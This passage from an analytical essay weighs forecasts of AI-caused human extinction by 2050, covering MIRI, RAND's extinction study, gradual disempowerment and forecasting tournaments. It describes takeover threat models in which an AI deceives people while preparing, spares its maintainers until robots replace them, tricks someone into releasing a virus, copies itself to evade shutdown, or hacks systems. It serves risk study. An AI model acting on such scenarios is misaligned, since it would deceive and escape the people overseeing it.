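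Competition with AI for resources may take time to become lethal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the pessimists as expecting the AI to "eventually" divert resources away from human use. MIRI thinks this could take only months, but someone who expects slower growth can accept the argument and still expect the deaths to come after 2050.

Some economists object that even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects may profit from leaving them alive. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) accepts that a superintelligence would probably be misaligned, but argues that misalignment and a vast gap in strength do not guarantee catastrophe. It first considers an AI that humans can still punish, then one that is too strong to punish but competes with rival AIs for what humans produce. In the third case the AI has no rivals, and in the bleakest it also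 has no long-term stake in humanity's future. The paper is a useful correction to the idea that the strong always destroy the weak. Its argument is most convincing for the first years after a takeover, when AIs might still want what people make. It is weaker for later years, when AIs may have as little use for human labor as people had for horses once cars arrived, a comparison MIRI makes.

### Disempowerment without an attack

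Some of the existential-risk leaders surveyed in February 2026 distinguished extinction from permanent disempowerment in their written comments. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another thought full extinction was "fairly hard" to bring about, and placed most of the risk in later effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. A third thought extinction was quite likely if people gave up control, whatever methods they had used to align the AI.

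They also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One respondent would not call it disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another asked how much control most people have over their time even now. Two respondents could therefore expect the same future and give different answers.

Humans might also lose power without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on people. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they do useful work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, the money goes elsewhere. A government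 funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Each step could be legal and even popular. A company that insists on human managers loses to one that doesn't, and the winner can spend its profits on lobbying against rules that protect human jobs. Nobody has to be attacked, and every AI system could be doing what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems wouldn't be enough to prevent a loss of control.

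Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or gain more, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Only absolute disempowerment leads towards extinction. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long. Even then, people would first have to lose their economic role, then their political influence, and then their food supply. It would be surprising if all of this happened to everyone on Earth by 2050, including people who grow their own food.

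Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let themselves lose influence so quietly. He objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as political movements, organised resistance and open conflict. People will respond to what they believe AI is about to do, so the expectation of losing control could cause upheaval before anyone has lost it. Most Americans already want AI companies to slow down or stop, which is some evidence of such feedback. But a war over AI might kill far more people by 2050 than a gradual loss of influence would.

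### Whether AI could physically kill everyone

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

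The RAND team set a strict standard for extinction. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could revive the species. A catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99994% of the world's 8.3 billion people to leave fewer than 5,000, the limit used in the 2022 tournament. The team reached a different conclusion for each of the three dangers it studied, according to Vermeer and to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

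| Danger | Could AI use it to cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way | Existing weapons are too few and people too spread out |
| Engineered disease | The team could not rule it out or say how likely it is | Isolated communities would survive the first wave |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear | People would have to miss a huge industrial effort |

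So the hypothesis held only in part. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for AI to bring about but is not out of the question. In his article he calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, which is slightly less cautious than the team's report. The team also considered combinations of disasters, in which one leaves too few people to withstand the next.

In all three cases, an AI would have to aim to cause extinction, control the relevant physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people while it prepared, and be able to keep running without human maintainers. The last requirement would be a serious constraint for some time. An AI that killed the people who run its power supply would shut itself down, so it would have a reason to keep them alive until robots could replace them. Soares says in the CNN story carried by Scripps News that once robots can build energy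 infrastructure and more robots, people could pass the point of no return without noticing. Elon Musk's company has repeatedly missed its own dates for bringing a humanoid robot to market, so such robots may not be close.

RAND's first condition is harder to accept. The team says none of its scenarios could happen by accident, and this may be true of the three it studied. But Greenblatt attributes 15 of his 25 percentage points to industrial expansion, in which no AI aims to kill everyone. RAND tested whether an AI could exterminate people with known weapons, so its findings have little bearing on an AI that makes the planet uninhabitable while doing something else.

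#### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, makes a different criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that conquerors rarely need to kill the population. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

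The example is slightly imperfect, since the German army had already overrun much of the country by then. But the general point is sound, and it makes extinction more likely in the long run than RAND's analysis of single attacks suggests. It also weakens the case for extinction by 2050, because an AI that can win by killing about one person in 8,000 could take over and leave almost everyone alive, and an AI with unlimited time has no need to hurry.

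#### Nuclear weapons

RAND's researchers and ÓhÉigeartaigh disagree with CNN's reporters, who wrote that nuclear weapons are generally understood to be capable of killing all human life. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. He cites one model in which a war between Russia and the United States kills more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, but leaves over 2 billion alive. Another research team predicts much less smoke and a milder outcome.

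These conclusions apply to the weapons that exist now. The Debrief quotes Geist, a RAND researcher, as saying that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it really wanted to. Soares worries about an AI that would develop its own weapons. It would need years of control over mines and factories, or technology that nobody has yet, so his objection is stronger for 2100 than for 2050.

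#### Engineered disease

Thomas Larsen and Eric Xing disagree in the CNN story about whether an AI could create a deadly virus. Larsen points out that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. He can easily imagine a much smarter system tricking someone into making and releasing a virus. Soares thinks such a system might not need a person, because it could use an automated laboratory.

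Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that a design is a long way from a working organism. He compares the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. If biology were as easy to engineer as Larsen supposes, he says, drug design would be easy too.

Xing is right about the present, but his argument will be much weaker if AI systems start to produce working drugs with few failed experiments. Larsen's argument has a different gap, because a virus that one deceived person releases might kill a great many people but not everyone. RAND's researchers thought that to kill everyone, an AI would also have to reach the isolated groups that survived an outbreak. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites experts who consider extinction from an engineered disease extremely unlikely but possible, and also Ord, who put the chance at 1 in 30 for the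 coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh himself thinks disease is more plausible as one of several causes of extinction than as the only one.

### Asking about extinction separately

Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is for a "catastrophic outcome" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026), and several surveys combine extinction with disempowerment. Greenblatt's ratio gives a rough idea of how much lower the survey answers would be if the question covered extinction alone.

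If a quarter of the combined risk is extinction, the AI Impacts median falls from 10% to 2.5% and the mean from 18.3% to 4.6%. The adjusted median is close to the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave for extinction by 2100. The existential-risk leaders' median falls from 25% to about 6%, which is consistent with the one respondent's estimate that extinction was below 10%. The true share could be lower, because Greenblatt's ratio applies to violent or sudden takeovers and a gradual loss of control would probably kill fewer people. It could also be higher, since some respondents may have been thinking of extinction through human misuse of AI.

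People who share MIRI's view would hardly change their answers, because they expect a takeover to kill everyone. Someone who agrees with Greenblatt and Shlegeris would move most of their probability to disempowerment. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave a higher figure when the question named a particular danger, so the two separate answers might also add up to more than the combined one. A survey could check this by randomly assigning half of its respondents the combined question and the rest the separate questions. It would also need a third option for people who expect humans to willingly hand the world over to successors who share their values.

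## Whether forecasters or AI specialists are the better guide

Even with better survey questions, readers would still have to decide whom to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, and the median AI expert put it at 1.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute says the two groups have "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, but only on questions that resolve soon. Many of the AI experts, who know the subject, entered the field because they already worried about it.

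The tournament's organisers hoped to combine these strengths. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first put superforecasters and experts in separate groups, then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill should have brought everyone to a good shared forecast. But the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts about AI stayed far apart.

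### The case for each group

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), cite one comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters in which questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. They also cite a study in which experts beat a simple extrapolation of past frequencies over 25 years, at least on some types of question, though their 25-year forecasts were much less accurate than their two-year ones. Twenty-five years is nearly the time from 2022 to 2050, but the study covered slow-moving trends in world politics, and an AI takeover might be sudden.

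People who side with the specialists argue that AI is harder for outsiders to judge than politics. Most adults have read about wars and elections all their lives, and past coups or treaties give them a base rate. In 2022, few people outside the field had a comparable picture of AI. People who side with the superforecasters reply that an AI could wipe out humanity only by winning a struggle against it, and that people who train language models have no special knowledge of armies or epidemics.

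Selection complicates the comparison, because 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers also gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. One reader of the results suspected that this list kept the experts' answers close to 5%. A participant who had forecast a 22% chance of extinction from AI thought other people were reluctant to go above the well-known estimates of about 10%. The same list could have raised some forecasts and lowered others.

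### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the institute's summary of the probabilities the groups had given to what AI went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
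|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The superforecasters had expected the first Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030, so they were ten and five years late.

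The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in AI, so the evidence is much weaker than that, perhaps little stronger than a single result. The evidence is a good reason to prefer the experts on how fast AI will improve, but they were often surprised too. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its newer panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

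On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Although different specialists may have answered the AI and climate questions, the experts in both fields expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and they were more accurate only on AI, where change was fast. Their greater accuracy on AI may come partly from a general tendency to expect a lot from technology.

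Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This makes it hard to use the scores to judge extinction forecasts, because a rule that always predicts no change would be right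 about human survival every year until humans went extinct.

The institute also divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their forecasts for 2100. The most accurate participants were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the rest. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

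That doesn't show skill is irrelevant, because with only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on who scores well and would hide a modest link. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. On Metaculus, giving more weight to users with better records did lower the forecasts of near-extinction, so the evidence from the two sources is mixed. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

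### Complaints from participants

Several participants thought the tournament was a poor test of either group. One said the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one. He recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity could not die out unless God decided it. Another remembered people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. One forecaster apparently predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live.

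Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, wrote that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly by asking each person to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions. This left little time for the most important ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many of his colleagues saw recent progress as another round of hype, and he failed to change their minds. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants, possibly including some of the AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments about extinction.

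Other evidence is more favourable. A participant replied that the best discussions came in the later stages, after some of the critics had dropped out. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading universities and companies. A few absurd answers also hardly change a median, and people who answered carelessly throughout would not have beaten the educated public so easily. But none of this shows that the typical superforecaster had thought hard about AI. To find out whether that mattered, the institute needed forecasters who would spend much longer on the question.

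### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The institute's follow-up study, which Karger discussed in his interview, ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The other 11 participants were concerned about AI. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

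The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change people's minds. Participants forecast 33 of these in about ten minutes each and spent around an hour on each of four.

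| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |

The study defines existential catastrophe more narrowly than most, as extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A takeover that left people numerous and prosperous would not count. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who shared the concerned group's general outlook, objected to this focus and thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome.

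The concerned group's median forecast is 32 times the sceptics' even for the death of 60% of humanity, so the remaining gap is not just about whether a few people in remote places would survive.

Ignorance of the arguments doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. In a survey at the end, each side could summarise the other's case well. The concerned group's median fell, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said governments and the public had responded to AI better than they expected. None of the concerned participants raised their forecasts. Because the institute had chosen sceptics who were still below 1% after months of debate in the tournament, it may have picked the people least likely to change their minds. The study is therefore good evidence that some well-informed, careful people remain unconvinced, but weaker evidence of what a typical forecaster would conclude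 after 80 hours.

The groups began from different assumptions. Sceptics said that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants said that many things would all have to go right for it to survive. If there are four such things and each has an even chance of happening, the sceptics' assumption gives an extinction risk of 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and the concerned group's gives about 94%. Sceptics also expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group compared AI to the arrival of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents.

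#### Agreement over a thousand years

The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, close to the concerned group's 40%, but the two groups differed greatly on when that harm was likely. Severe harm here means extinction, the loss of half the population, or average wellbeing falling below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these harms | Sceptics | Concerned |
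|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than 30% because each is the median answer to a separate question. The median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

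### How to value a question

The researchers wanted questions whose answers would change minds, so they needed a way to compare candidates. A good question has a reasonable chance of either answer, and the two answers must lead to different forecasts. A question about a dramatic event that almost nobody expects is a poor choice, because the answer will probably be "no", which would teach people little.

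For one person, the value of a question is the share of their uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is

**H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)**

It is zero when *p* is 0 or 1, and highest at 50%. In an example from the study, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate of the risk will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Her uncertainty is 0.500 now, and would be 0.593 after a yes and 0.435 after a no. On average, she expects it to be

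0.35 × 0.593 + 0.65 × 0.435 = 0.490

which is about 2% lower than before. That is a fairly good score by the study's standards. Even when the researchers looked at each person's single best question, the median was only 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

To see whether an answer would bring two people together, the researchers measured what each would gain, on the logarithmic score, by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For forecasts *p* and *q*, these gains add up to

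**D = (p − q) × [ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − ln(q ÷ (1 − q))]**

The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The table shows the forecasts of the pair in the middle of the ranking, a sceptic and a concerned participant called Blake and Yael in the study.

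| | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.135 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.603 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.923 |

Blake thought a yes 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. The researchers combined these by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives 22.2%. The disagreement they should expect after the answer is

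0.222 × 1.603 + 0.778 × 0.923 = 1.074

or about 5% less than 1.135. (The study puts this as a fall in the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 points, which applies the same percentage to the gap. Averaging the gaps themselves gives 21.7.)

Learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between Blake and Yael, though it wouldn't bring them to a middle view. If the answer is yes, both become more worried and the gap grows. A no is more likely, and it would narrow the gap by making Yael less worried.

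No single question could have closed most of the gap. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%. If they did, their forecast should already be higher. The conditional forecasts were also unstable. Concerned participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if AI killed people in two incidents by 2030, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, their median estimate was 37%. After an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17%, which was lower than their estimate if the incidents did not happen.

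#### Whom each side would listen to

For both groups, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median risk estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates in response to the same news. The sceptics would respond most if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI rose to 5% or more, which would raise their own median to 1%.

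Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take changes in their peers' views as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply follow their peers. But each side would take that sign seriously mainly from people whose reasoning it already trusts. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a journal article on the project, presents it as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration. If people can't agree on whose change of mind counts as evidence, asking them to defer to "the experts" won't settle their disagreement.

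### Whether underestimating AI means underestimating extinction

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so they may have underestimated the risk of extinction too. This inference is partly sound, because faster progress weakens one of their reasons for low forecasts and leaves more years before 2050 in which AI could cause harm. Their errors about AI were also large enough that their forecasts about it deserve less trust than their general record would suggest.

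But the inference alone can't support a large increase. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the tournament's participants agreed much more about near-term AI than about its risks. In the follow-up study, the concerned group gave an 88% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. Yet their forecasts of existential catastrophe by the same year differed by a factor of about 170. If the sceptics became certain that such AI would arrive, and changed nothing else, their forecast of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

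Participants also said in advance how they would respond to several kinds of progress.

| If AI does this by 2030 | Sceptics' risk: yes / no | Concerned group's risk: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| Solves novel mathematics problems | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 23.75% |
| Writes review articles and popular apps on its own | 0.20% / 0.10% | 21% / 21% |
| Shows power-seeking that leads its developers to try to disable it | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% / 17.8% |

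Success in mathematics would have made the concerned group slightly less worried, so an Olympiad gold is weak evidence about extinction by either side's standards. Behaviour matters more to them. Hacking by an AI counts as power-seeking in the third row, so the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may come close to meeting that row's condition, depending on whether OpenAI's response amounts to disabling the system. Even if the condition were clearly met, the median sceptic's forecast would be only 0.2%.

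People don't always know how they will react, however. Concerned participants mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet some lowered them during the study because governments were paying more attention. A sceptic who has watched AI pass one supposed barrier after another might likewise become more worried than they predicted. We can also already see which forecasts underestimated AI's progress by 2025, but it will take decades to show that a forecast overestimated deaths by 2050. The results so far would therefore look bad for the sceptics even if they were right about extinction.

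A reader can use one group's estimate of the chance that AGI arrives by 2050 and the other group's estimate of the risk of extinction if it does.

| Whom to trust on arrival | Whom to trust on what follows | Extinction from AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (20.5%) | Superforecasters (0.15%) | 0.03% |
| AI experts (46%) | Superforecasters (0.15%) | 0.07% |
| Superforecasters (20.5%) | AI experts (2.4%) | 0.5% |
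| AI experts (46%) | AI experts (2.4%) | 1.1% |

The near-term results favour the AI specialists on when advanced AI will arrive, but that only justifies moving from the first row to the second. Neither group has a track record on what happens after that. AI specialists should know more than anyone else about whether training will produce AI with dangerous goals. But whether such an AI could kill people everywhere also depends on weapons, disease, food and government, where their expertise gives them little advantage. Someone who trusts the specialists on the first question but doubts them on the second would put the risk of extinction between 0.07% and 1.1%.
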